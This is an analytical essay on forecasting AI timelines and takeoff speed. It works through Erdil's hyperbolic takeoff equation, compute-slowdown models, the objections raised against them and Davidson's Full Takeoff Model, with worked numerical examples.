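Ege Erdil also expects growth to slow, but forecasts a much later date. Erdil's median estimate in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) was about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. That is a slightly easier target than AGI as Davidson defines it, which also covers the thinking involved in manual jobs.

Part of the case is an extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue to the value of all remote work. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so remote work in the US is worth $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so the same calculation for the world gives $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer remote jobs.

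If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its growth had been closer to linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil thought this too pessimistic and chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. The precedent is internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

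The straight line's prediction has been far too low. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up $19.6 billion from the quarter before. That increase adds $78 billion to the annual rate, almost four times what the line predicts for one quarter. Revenue doubled in a year, with no sign of the 30% fall in growth. Quarterly growth was 18% in the period to July, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026), and 20% in the next.

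A slowdown could still be close. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*, the company expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, which has an extra week, so weekly revenue would grow by only 4%. That forecast may be cautious, since revenue came in 7% above the midpoint of Nvidia's previous one.

Nvidia's revenue is now running at $463 billion a year. If it keeps growing 103% a year, it will reach $20 trillion in early 2032, close to the date that a constant growth rate implied in 2025. If its growth rate instead falls by 30% with each doubling of revenue from now on, it will get there around 2043, close to Erdil's original median. The strong results since 2025 are good evidence against straight-line growth, but they do little to show whether the growth rate will hold or fall.

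If customers paid one chip company $20 trillion in 2032, that would be about 13% of world output. This is within the 10–20% that Erdil thinks society could spend on improving AI, but above Davidson's 10% limit for compute. Customers could hardly afford it unless AI was already replacing a lot of paid work.

Erdil's other argument depends more directly on the budget. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much compute as the people it replaces, so a natural date for the automation of remote work is when AI systems have more computing power than all human brains combined. If chip prices keep falling at their past rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. With 3% growth, $10 trillion would be 4–5% of world output by then. Spending half as much would delay reaching any given amount of compute by two and a half years.

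Erdil still gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. He also expects output to grow much faster eventually, once AI has automated much of the economy. A fixed share of output would then pay for rapidly growing compute.

### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most direct estimate. They use METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task would take a human professional if AI can complete it with a given reliability, usually 50%. Their model has two equations:

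time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The constant β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows progress through both training and algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this makes the growth rate of the time horizon proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth.

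To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within these families, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training compute. They don't treat the evidence as decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains levelled off slightly at the largest sizes.

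The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

Different assumptions can make the slowdown smaller or larger. If human researchers also contribute to algorithms, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if extra compute gradually becomes less useful, as the levelling-off may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

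A simpler calculation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows why growth rates matter so much. If time horizons took twice as long to double, AI would become able to complete month-long tasks 4.8 years later. If current time horizons were only half as long as METR measured, the delay would be 0.6 years. METR expected compute limits to slow progress somewhat, but thought more investment in algorithms would partly offset this.

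Construction times could slow the growth of compute even if funding continues. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but larger clusters need new data centres and eventually new chip factories. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay the stages that follow. By this estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster would be built in about 2035 instead of 2030. Enough money and political will could shorten these lead times, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

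None of this had shown up in the leading developers' spending by late 2026. In 2025, Epoch AI put the growth in OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, its *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

AI capabilities have also improved faster than these forecasts assumed. Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. Wiblin reports a doubling every four months since mid-2024, and by July 2026 the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. At that pace, models would be able to complete month-long tasks (about 170 working hours) in the second half of 2027. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would be too late to delay that milestone, so its effect on AGI depends on how much is left to do by then.

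### Progress without more spending

Algorithms might keep improving even if spending stalls. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only limit on algorithmic research, which rules out rapid improvement by AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this is possible, because better AI could find better algorithms, which would produce better AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

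*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. Some of the most valuable innovations help much more at large scale, so frontier developers have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers have gained far less. Researchers without much compute could miss such an innovation because it may look unimpressive in a small experiment. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson considers whether the important improvements show up in small models to be a key disagreement. If they do, researchers can find them without larger budgets.

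The available measurements don't yet show AI research sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that progress could accelerate without more compute or staff if each one-point gain on Epoch's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9% and rising. The estimate dates from September, before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, so it may already be too low.

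The arrival date depends heavily on which side of the disagreement is right. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. In the earlier case, spending grows 60% a year and then hits a 10% ceiling. If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the growth rate of effective compute falls by only 22% at the ceiling. If they slow in proportion to compute, it falls by 59%. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude of effective compute would lower the yearly chance of AGI by the same percentages.

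### Why the date and the budget go together

A forecaster can't draw the arrival date, T, and AI's share of world output, f, independently, because AI spending determines the share and also helps determine the date. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, AI spending grows 80% a year and AGI arrives in 2030, when that spending is 7.5% of world output, or $10.7 trillion a year. In the other, investors lose confidence, the share stays at 0.8%, and AGI arrives in 2050. World output is then 80% larger than in 2030, but AI spending is only $2.1 trillion a year.

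The average budget over the two futures is $6.4 trillion. Multiplying the average share by the average output, as if the two were independent, gives $8.4 trillion, which is 30% too high.

The same mistake can overstate how much room AI spending has to grow after a late AGI. If spending grows 60% a year until AGI arrives in 2028, it reaches about 1.9% of output, and that share can still rise fivefold before it reaches a 10% ceiling. If AGI arrives in 2045, after more than a decade at that ceiling, AI spending is already $22 trillion a year. This is far more than in 2028, but the share can't rise any further, so AGI can increase spending only by making the economy grow faster or by leading people to accept a higher ceiling.

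## Calculating takeoff time from the resources available

To turn a budget into a takeoff speed, a forecaster needs a rule for how quickly spending improves AI. Ege Erdil proposed one in 2022 in *Hyperbolic takeoff*, a winning entry in an essay contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The rule is a single equation that gives takeoff times from a few months to several years, depending on its inputs.

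Erdil's takeoff starts when AGI arrives and ends when the equation's output becomes infinite. As with Roodman's model, the end point is only a date by which the equation must have stopped holding because of something it leaves out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reads such dates this way and isn't sure anyone in the field takes them literally.

### The equation

Erdil's model has two main quantities. One is x, the yearly output of AI systems. The other is what people spend each year on improving AI, which we can call h. Both are fractions of world output in 2022, which Erdil rounds to $100 trillion. Before AGI, people are the bottleneck in AI development, so AI's output grows at a pace that depends only on their spending:

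dx/dt = r × h^(1+b)

The left side is the yearly increase in AI's output. The constant r sets the speed, and b is the exponent from Roodman's model of economic history. Doubling the spending doubles the yearly increase if b is zero and multiplies it by 2.8 if b is 0.5.

After AGI, AI can do the work of improving AI, so its output counts as part of the budget:

dx/dt = r × (x + h)^(1+b)

AI contributes directly by finding better designs and training methods, and indirectly by enlarging the economy that pays for AI development. If human spending stays constant, we can let x stand for the whole budget, which simplifies the equation:

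dx/dt = r × x^(1+b)

The growth rate is then r × x^b, which rises as x rises. To find how long takeoff lasts, put everything that involves x on one side and integrate from the starting budget, x0:

x0^(−b) − x^(−b) = b × r × t

As x grows without limit, x^(−b) shrinks to zero. The time from AGI to infinity is therefore:

t = 1 / (b × r × x0^b)

When b is 0.5, takeoff time is inversely proportional to the square root of the starting budget. Doubling world output at arrival cuts the time by 29%, and cutting the AI share from 100% to 10% makes it 3.2 times as long. Each doubling of x also takes 29% less time than the one before.

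### Estimating the two constants

Erdil uses a value of about 0.5 for b, from the historical fit in Roodman's (2020) *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. A quick check suggests that b can't be much larger. If the world economy was growing 0.1% a year in AD 1, the equation reaches infinity 1,000 / b years later, which is around AD 1000 if b is 1 and around AD 2000 if b is 0.5.

Erdil applies the same exponent to AI because b has no units of time. If all of history had run a thousand times faster, r would be a thousand times larger, but b would be unchanged. Two systems that improve themselves at very different speeds could therefore share the same b, though this isn't evidence that AI's exponent matches the historical one.

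For r, Erdil looked at the AI industry. AI revenue was about $50 billion in 2021 and would be about $60 billion in 2022, and investment in 2021 was about $100 billion. The increase in revenue was 0.0001 of world output and the investment was 0.001, so:

0.0001 = r × 0.001^1.5

This gives r ≈ 3.2, which Erdil rounds to 3. Roodman's fit to economic history corresponds to about 0.05 in the same units, so by this estimate AI improves about 60 times as fast as human civilisation did with the same relative resources.

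Erdil used imprecise inputs, picking round numbers that roughly fit three estimates. The research firm Gartner put AI software revenue in 2021 at $51 billion. Tortoise Intelligence put total AI investment that year at $77.5 billion, more than twice the 2020 figure, while the OECD had already counted over $75 billion going into AI start-ups in 2020.

If AGI had arrived in 2022 and the world had immediately put its entire output into improving it, x0 would be 1 and the time to infinity would be 1 / (0.5 × 3) years, or 8 months. World output would double for the first time after about 70 days. Erdil took this as moderately strong evidence against a takeoff of about a month if AGI came soon, because even an impossibly large budget wouldn't make it that fast.

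The example also assumes that world growth jumps from about 3% to about 300% a year on the day AGI arrives, which is implausible. Erdil calls the assumption about spending "fishy". A more realistic budget is 10–20% of world output, because trying to buy more would mostly raise prices. At that share, the economy would have to be five to ten times larger before the 8-month result applied. Erdil dates this to 2060–2080, but at 3% growth the economy would reach that size in 2076–2100.

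### Arrival dates and shares

For other cases, the starting budget is the AI share, f, multiplied by world output at arrival relative to 2022:

x0 = f × Y(T) / Y(2022)

The table uses 3% growth from 2022, b = 0.5 and r = 3.16. The last three columns give the months from AGI to infinity.

| Arrival | World output (2022 = 1) | 1% share | 10% share | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.19 | 69 | 22 | 16 |
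| 2035 | 1.47 | 63 | 20 | 14 |
| 2060 | 3.07 | 43 | 14 | 10 |

(Dividing the $136 trillion projected for 2028 by Erdil's $100 trillion would count inflation as growth and make the takeoff times about 6% too short.)

The share of the world economy devoted to AI development affects takeoff time much more than the date AGI arrives. Raising the share from 1% to 10% cuts takeoff time by 68%, while delaying AGI from 2028 to 2060 cuts it by 38%. A delay from 2028 to 2040 cuts it by only about a sixth, from 22 months to 18. Only an economic boom before AGI could make the date matter much more. If AI had already made the economy 20 times as large as in 2026, takeoff would take about five months with a 10% share.

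For an early arrival, the 1% column may be more accurate than the other two. Goldman Sachs projects an AI share of 1.4% in 2028, and chipmakers couldn't supply enough chips for several times that share within a year or two. Starting from 1.4%, takeoff lasts almost five years.

Devoting a smaller share of world output to AI lengthens the start of takeoff but not the end. With a 10% share in 2028, AI's budget takes 15 months to grow tenfold and match total world output at arrival. The remaining 7 months are the same as if all world output had gone to AI from the first day. Starting with a 1% share adds 47 months, the time the budget takes to reach 10% of world output at arrival. A forecaster interested in large but finite changes can use this breakdown without taking a view on whether growth becomes infinite.

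### Erdil's two sets of beliefs

Erdil was uncertain about all the inputs, so gave each a probability distribution and ran the equation on random draws. The range in the table covers one standard deviation either side of the middle value, or about two-thirds of the probability.

| Input | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, b | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Speed, r | 3 | 1–9 |
| World output at arrival (2022 = 1) | 90 | 7–1,100 |
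| AI share | 6.7% | 2.2–20% |

Erdil then replaced the distribution for world output with one that matched the expectations of Metaculus forecasters, who thought AGI would arrive in a smaller economy. Takeoff became about three times as long:

| Beliefs about world output | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
| Metaculus forecasters' | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years |

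Erdil concluded that, other things being equal, the later someone expects AGI, the faster they should expect takeoff to be. The direction follows from the equation, but the factor of three depends on a forecast that the world economy will grow to 90 times its 2022 size, which would take about 150 years at 3% growth. Erdil did expect a great deal of growth first. In another winning essay, described in Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, Erdil's preferred model had about ten more doublings of world output, roughly a thousandfold increase, before growth moved into a faster phase.

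Other forecasts of output are much lower. Barnett's Metaculus question, *What will be the real world GDP*, collects forecasts of world output in the year someone deploys AGI. In October 2024 the median answer was $165.5 trillion, with quartiles of $120.3 trillion and $410.2 trillion. With Erdil's middle values for everything else, the median gives a takeoff of 2 years, the lower quartile 2.4 years, and the upper quartile 1.3 years.

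Erdil's later views also imply a slower takeoff. In 2025, Erdil's median estimate was that AI able to do all remote work was about 20 years away. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the economy has grown 3% a year, the middle values give a takeoff time of 1.8 years instead of three months.

The arrival date contributes little to the uncertainty about takeoff time. With AGI in 2028 and Erdil's distributions for b, r and the share, the median takeoff is about 2.4 years, and the middle half of the distribution runs from 1 to 5.4 years. With AGI in 2060, the median is 1.5 years and the middle half runs from 0.6 to 3.4 years, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The largest source of uncertainty is r, which could lengthen or shorten takeoff by a factor of 3, while the uncertainty about the share changes it by a factor of only 1.7.

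### Estimating r from recent spending

AI revenue and investment have both grown enormously since 2021, so it is worth repeating the estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning somewhere around $20–30 billion a year in late 2025 and about $110 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. That is an increase of very roughly $100 billion a year. Investment could be the $416 billion that the hyperscalers spent in 2025 or the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs estimates for all AI investment in 2026. With the 2025 figure and world output of $128 trillion:

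100 / 128,000 = r × (416 / 128,000)^1.5

This gives r ≈ 4.2. The table compares the choices, and the last column assumes that AGI arrives in 2028 with 10% of world output available for AI development.

| Investment | Amount | r | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's figure for 2021 | $100 billion | 3.2 | 1.8 years |
| Hyperscalers' capex, 2025 | $416 billion | 4.2 | 1.5 years |
| All AI investment, 2026 | $1 trillion | 1.1 | 5.4 years |
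| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | $13 billion | about 750 | 3 days |

Erdil compared one year's investment with revenue growth over the following year, so the hyperscalers' 2025 figure is the closest match. It gives a value of r surprisingly close to the original. Some of this agreement must be luck, because Gartner counted revenue from all AI software, while the newer revenue figure covers only two companies, and the hyperscalers' total includes spending that doesn't improve AI.

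The equation makes a prediction that someone could check at the end of 2027. If r is still about 3.2, the $1 trillion the world is investing in 2026 should add roughly $300 billion to yearly AI revenue in 2027. If r is closer to 1.1, the same investment should add about $100 billion.

### Gwern's objection, and where to draw the boundary

The 3-day takeoff in the last row of the table comes from the same formula as the others, though it looks like a mistake. A similar problem came up in the discussion of *Hyperbolic takeoff* on the forum LessWrong, where the writer Gwern objected to Erdil's cost figures for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Erdil had used Ajeya Cotra's estimate that developing a large model costs 10 to 100 times as much as the final training run, which put the cost of developing GPT-3 at $100 million to $1 billion.

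Gwern replied that OpenAI didn't have $1 billion to spend on GPT-3, and recalled Sam Altman, the company's head, putting the total at around $20 million. OpenAI had trained many tiny models to predict how a big one would perform, then trained the big one once, so the final run took about 90% of the computation. A multiplier of two or three would therefore be much more sensible than 10 to 100. If costs were that low, AI models were earning substantially more than developers had spent on them.

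Erdil admitted that it would have been better to ask Gwern before publishing, but still thought $20 million sounded low. At $200 an hour, that amount would pay 100 people for only about 120 days each. Erdil also argued that the equation works better with investment in the whole field, because each developer benefits from the others' work.

GPT-3's cost isn't used to calculate r, so Gwern's objection leaves the 8 months unchanged. Erdil's reply about the whole field matters more, because r depends on how much of the field is counted. If the AI industry of 2021 were divided into 100 identical companies, each would have a hundredth of the revenue growth and a hundredth of the investment. The equation raises investment to the power of 1.5, which turns a hundredth into a thousandth, so r would be ten times larger for one company than for the industry. Estimating r from GPT-3 alone, with $200 million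 of new revenue on a cost of $20 million, would give a takeoff of less than an hour for an AGI backed by all of world output.

The value of r depends on which spending is counted as having helped to produce the revenue. Counting the whole field's spending seems better than counting one company's, since developers hire from one another, read the same research and buy the same chips. But AI also depends on earlier investment in ordinary computing, and there is no obvious reason to exclude it. Including it would lower r and lengthen takeoff.

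### How much depends on the exponent

In Erdil's figures for 2021, every $10 of investment came with $1 of extra yearly revenue. If that ratio held at every scale, AI that reinvested all its revenue would grow about 10% a year. The 300% yearly growth in the 8-month example comes entirely from b. World output is 1,000 times the 2021 investment, and when b is 0.5, each dollar in a budget that size brings in about 32 times as much extra revenue as in 2021.

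That is a big extrapolation, and in the short run the evidence suggests the opposite, since each extra dollar buys less when spending on chips jumps. Over longer periods there are good reasons to expect some increasing returns, because a discovery costs the same however many machines use it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes a related argument. For most of history, a richer world could support more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer still. That loop weakened when richer people began having fewer children, but factories can make more AI workers whenever there is money to pay for them. The paper examines whether this could speed up world growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year, far below the 300% in the example.

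The value of b also affects r, because Erdil worked out r by assuming that b is 0.5. Here is the result of re-estimating r from the same 2021 figures with other exponents:

| b | r | Takeoff from a budget of 10% of 2022 output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 years |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 1.1 years |

Erdil's simulation misses most of this effect because it draws b and r independently. If r stayed at 3.2, all three takeoff times would be close to two years.

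Estimates of the exponent from AI research are lower than 0.5 and much less certain. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies an equation of the same form for self-improving software and illustrates it with an exponent of 0.39. This is 1.40, a measure of how much extra research labour helps, minus 1.01, a measure of how fast ideas get harder to find. Both are central estimates from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). With this exponent and r re-estimated to match, AGI in 2028 with a 10% share takes about four years to reach infinity instead of 22 months.

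The exponent could also be zero or negative. Li and colleagues cite one estimate with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the ratio of the two measures. They fit a distribution to that range and get a 26% chance that the ratio is below 1, in which case progress never runs away. Erdil's distribution for b gives almost no chance of a zero or negative value, since zero is five standard deviations below the middle value.

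The claim that a later AGI takes off faster depends on b being above zero. If b were zero, AI would grow at the same percentage rate whatever the starting budget, so the size of the economy at arrival wouldn't affect takeoff speed. If b were negative, a larger starting budget would mean slower percentage growth.

The software estimates don't settle the question, because they leave out the money and chips that a growing economy would supply. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two loops that can reinforce each other. In the technological loop, advances in one field speed up research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Erdil's single exponent combines both loops, so it could reasonably be higher than an estimate for software alone.

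Erdil holds r constant during takeoff, which assumes that research doesn't get much harder. Suppose instead that r falls by 20% each time AI's budget doubles, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. The effective exponent then drops from 0.5 to about 0.18, and takeoff lasts about five years instead of 22 months. If r falls by 29% with each doubling, the increasing returns disappear and AI grows at a steady rate. A modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find would therefore remove the singularity, and nobody has measured that tendency for AI that does its own research.

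### Work that can't run in parallel

Another commenter on LessWrong asked why Amdahl's law wouldn't limit takeoff. The law describes how much faster a computation can run when it is split among many processors. If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, the whole job can never run more than 20 times faster, because that 5% takes as long as before. The commenter said that machine learning is close to the best case for splitting up work, but that an AGI still couldn't improve itself simply by adding processors.

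Erdil agreed that the law applies but replied, first, that the estimate of r comes from real AI development and so already reflects such obstacles, which may be why AI comes out only one or two orders of magnitude faster than civilisation. His second reply was that developers can redesign AI to suit parallel work, as they did when they replaced recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, with transformers, which process many parts of it at once.

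The reply about r is weaker than it looks, because an r from 2021 reflects the obstacles at 2021 spending. Under Amdahl's law, each added processor helps less as the number of processors grows, whereas in Erdil's equation each dollar has a larger effect as the budget rises.

Time lags are a more serious problem for the equation. A better AI can't speed up the next round of research until someone has trained and deployed it, and new chips don't help until they are in a data centre. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this loop the generation time, and shows that output can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues similarly prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity from their equation, though AI still grows faster than exponentially. With a three-month delay and their central estimates, the logarithm of AI's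 capability doubles about every six months.

A delay also changes the early part of takeoff, which matters more in practice. Suppose AI's output takes a year to turn into better AI:

dx/dt = r × x(t − 1)^(1+b)

Here x(t − 1) is the budget a year earlier. With this delay, if AGI arrives in 2028 and the share is 10%, the budget takes three years to grow tenfold, compared with 15 months in Erdil's version. A one-year delay is a fair guess for hardware, since large data centres take up to two years to build. It is probably too long for software, which developers can update in weeks.

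Ord also questions the assumption that progress depends on a power of x, which economists use largely because it is convenient. If the yearly increase were proportional to x × log(x) instead, AI would always grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. It would be very hard to distinguish such curves using early data.

### Reinvesting all of AI's output

Erdil limits the AI share at the start of takeoff but not afterwards. In the equation, all of AI's output goes back into improving AI, and none goes to medicine, housing or anything else.

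If society kept the AI share at f throughout, the budget would be a fraction f of total output, Y, every year. Measuring Y relative to 2022, and letting all economic growth come from AI, the equation becomes:

dY/dt = r × (f × Y)^(1+b)

The time to infinity is then:

t = 1 / (b × r × f^(1+b) × Y(T)^b)

If AGI arrives in 2028, holding the share constant at 20% lengthens the takeoff from 16 months to 6.5 years, and holding it at 10% lengthens the takeoff from 22 months to 18 years. The economy would initially grow by about 31% a year at the 20% share and about 11% at the 10% share. Those rates are still very high, but they are much easier to reconcile with the time needed to build factories and power stations than 300% growth.

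The arrival date has the same proportional effect as before, so a delay from 2028 to 2060 still cuts takeoff time by 38%. But the share now matters far more, because the formula raises it to the power of 1.5 instead of 0.5. Halving the share makes takeoff 2.8 times as long. Offsetting that would require an economy eight times as large, which would take about 70 years of growth at 3%.

A constant share is probably too pessimistic. If AI were doubling the economy every few years, investors would want to reinvest most of its earnings, and people could consume more each year even while the AI share rose. The truth likely lies between the two versions, but they differ by a factor of five at a 20% share and ten at a 10% share.

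### If AGI arrives gradually

Up to this point AI goes from doing none of the work of improving AI to doing all of it on a single day. Erdil also tried a gradual version:

dx/dt = r × (h + x)^(ρ(1+b)) × h^((1−ρ)(1+b))

The new quantity, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far AI can replace people in AI development. The equation reduces to the pre-AGI version when ρ is 0 and to the post-AGI version when ρ is 1. Runaway growth begins when ρ passes 1 / (1 + b), which is two-thirds if b is 0.5. It therefore begins before AGI, while people are still doing an important part of the work.

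Erdil had too little data to estimate how ρ would rise, so the simulations used a range of plausible paths. World output typically grew 30–70% in the year before the singularity, and signs of AGI appeared a year or two before it. Whether the takeoff was slow by Christiano's test depended on the path. Erdil concluded that there was a 50% chance that output would double in four years before it doubled in one, a 75% chance that it would double in eight years before it doubled in two, and a 95% chance that AGI would have a big effect on growth years before the singularity.

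There is now some evidence about ρ, at least within AI companies. GovAI reports that AI systems at Anthropic did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If ρ were 0.26, doubling the combined budget of people and AI while human spending stayed fixed would speed up progress by about 31%, well short of what is required for a runaway. The true value may be rising fast, but it is probably lower than 0.26 because ρ covers everything that goes into improving AI, including chip design and manufacturing.

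The wider economy shows no sign of the run-up. The IMF's growth forecast of 3.4% for 2027 is about a tenth of the lowest rate that Erdil's simulations typically produced in the final year. AI could still improve much faster than the wider economy responds, but the equation can't represent that because it uses one number for both.

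## Simulating the economy and AI progress together

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, treats AI's abilities and the size of the economy as separate quantities that affect each other. The user enters assumptions about how hard AGI is to train, how much progress research produces and how quickly people would raise spending on AI. From these, the simulation calculates when AGI arrives, the level of world output and the share of that output spent on AI.

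The model extends Cotra's Bio Anchors, in which chips and algorithms improve at fairly steady rates. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes two main changes. The rates of improvement now depend on research spending, and AI does part of the work, including AI research, before AGI arrives.

### The effective FLOP gap

The model assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. The median guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* is 10^36 FLOP, ten times Bio Anchors' median for transformative AI, because AGI is harder to achieve. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training runs from any year can be compared using effective compute, which adjusts for the difference between their algorithms and those of 2020.

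The effective FLOP gap is how much effective compute must grow to get from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, which puts the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP. He thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

The evidence is indirect. One argument starts from the estimate that people with 10% larger brains might score about 4.5 IQ points higher. If AI models followed the same pattern far outside the human range, a model ten times larger would gain about 110 points, enough to go from doing few paid tasks to doing nearly all of them. Closing that gap would take about 100 times the training compute, because a larger model also needs more data.

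One extrapolation of GPT models' test scores suggests a wider gap, with the first benchmark reaching 90% about four orders of magnitude of compute before the last one does. The *Takeoff speeds report* raises this to about five because paid work varies more than language benchmarks do. The difficulty of automating part of a job suggests a narrower gap. An AI that can write a presentation but can't plan it may save little time, so companies might automate very little until AI can do almost everything.

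A reviewer of the draft objected to how Davidson combined this evidence. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that several of the estimates are lower limits, so averaging them is a mistake. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four, not the average of three. This seems right, and a larger gap would make takeoff slower. The reviewer also gives little weight to evidence from single skills such as the game of Go, where AI passed the best players long before it could do most other work.

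### One step of the simulation

At each step, the model first calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, then looks up what share of tasks AI can perform at that level. With the best-guess inputs, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks, about 5 × 10^33 for half, and 10^36 for all.

The model also checks that there is enough compute to run the necessary copies, and there usually is. Davidson estimates that by the time someone can afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs.

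Automation then raises output and speeds up research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines many tasks, and more work on one task only partly makes up for too little on another. If AI automates a fraction a of the tasks, and we leave out machines and equipment, the gain in output lies between two limits:

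smallest gain = 1 / (1 − a)

largest gain = 1 / (1 − a)^3

The smallest gain comes from people moving to the tasks AI hasn't automated. The largest would require unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. The exponent of 3 reflects a guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit everything else.

| Tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
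| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

In the full model, neither people nor AI can do the work of machines and equipment, so even unlimited AGIs couldn't raise output indefinitely. With no extra equipment, they would raise GDP about sixfold according to Davidson's summary (fourfold in the longer draft) and hardware research about a hundredfold. The compute available for experiments limits software research.

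The extra research improves chips and algorithms, the larger economy pays for more chips, and both feed into the next training run.

As a rough example, suppose the largest training run has reached 10^32 FLOP and AI can automate 20% of tasks. Without help from AI, software would improve by 31% a year, FLOP per dollar by 23%, and spending on the largest run by 132%. These are continuous rates, so they add up to 186%, and effective compute would grow 6.4-fold in a year.

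Suppose automation raises research by 50%, which is within the range in the table. Software and hardware progress would at first be 50% faster, and effective compute would grow 8.4-fold. The next year's AI could automate about 36% of tasks instead of 34%. At this stage, most of the growth still comes from spending.

If research is four times as productive by the time AI can automate half of all tasks, progress in software and hardware would at first multiply effective compute by almost nine each year, even if spending didn't grow.

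World output matters less than research in this loop. If economic growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run would grow four percentage points faster, a small addition to 132%. The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that automation starts to matter for software and hardware, compared with rising human investment, when AI can do about 25% of tasks. It starts to matter for spending on compute when AI can do about 45%.

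### When investors wake up

Davidson uses "wake up" to mean the moment when investors and governments realise how much AI could be worth. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. If 20% of tasks are worth $10 trillion a year, 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year.

After that, most kinds of spending grow faster:

| Input | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
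| World spending on compute | 22% | 22% |
| Largest run's share of the world's compute | 55% | 110% |
| Human investment in hardware research | 4% | 17% |
| Human investment in software research | 20% | 25% |

These are also continuous rates, so 110% means the share triples every year. The draft gives both 75% and 110% for this rate. The summary describes a tripling but gives 72%, which is closer to a doubling. The interactive version of the model uses 110%.

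Davidson limits spending to 10% of world output for all compute and 1% for the largest training run, which can use at most a tenth of the world's compute. The *Takeoff speeds report* still gives the limit for all compute as 30% in places, which is probably left over from an earlier version. It also lets spending on hardware research reach 3% of world output, whereas Davidson's summary caps it at 1%.

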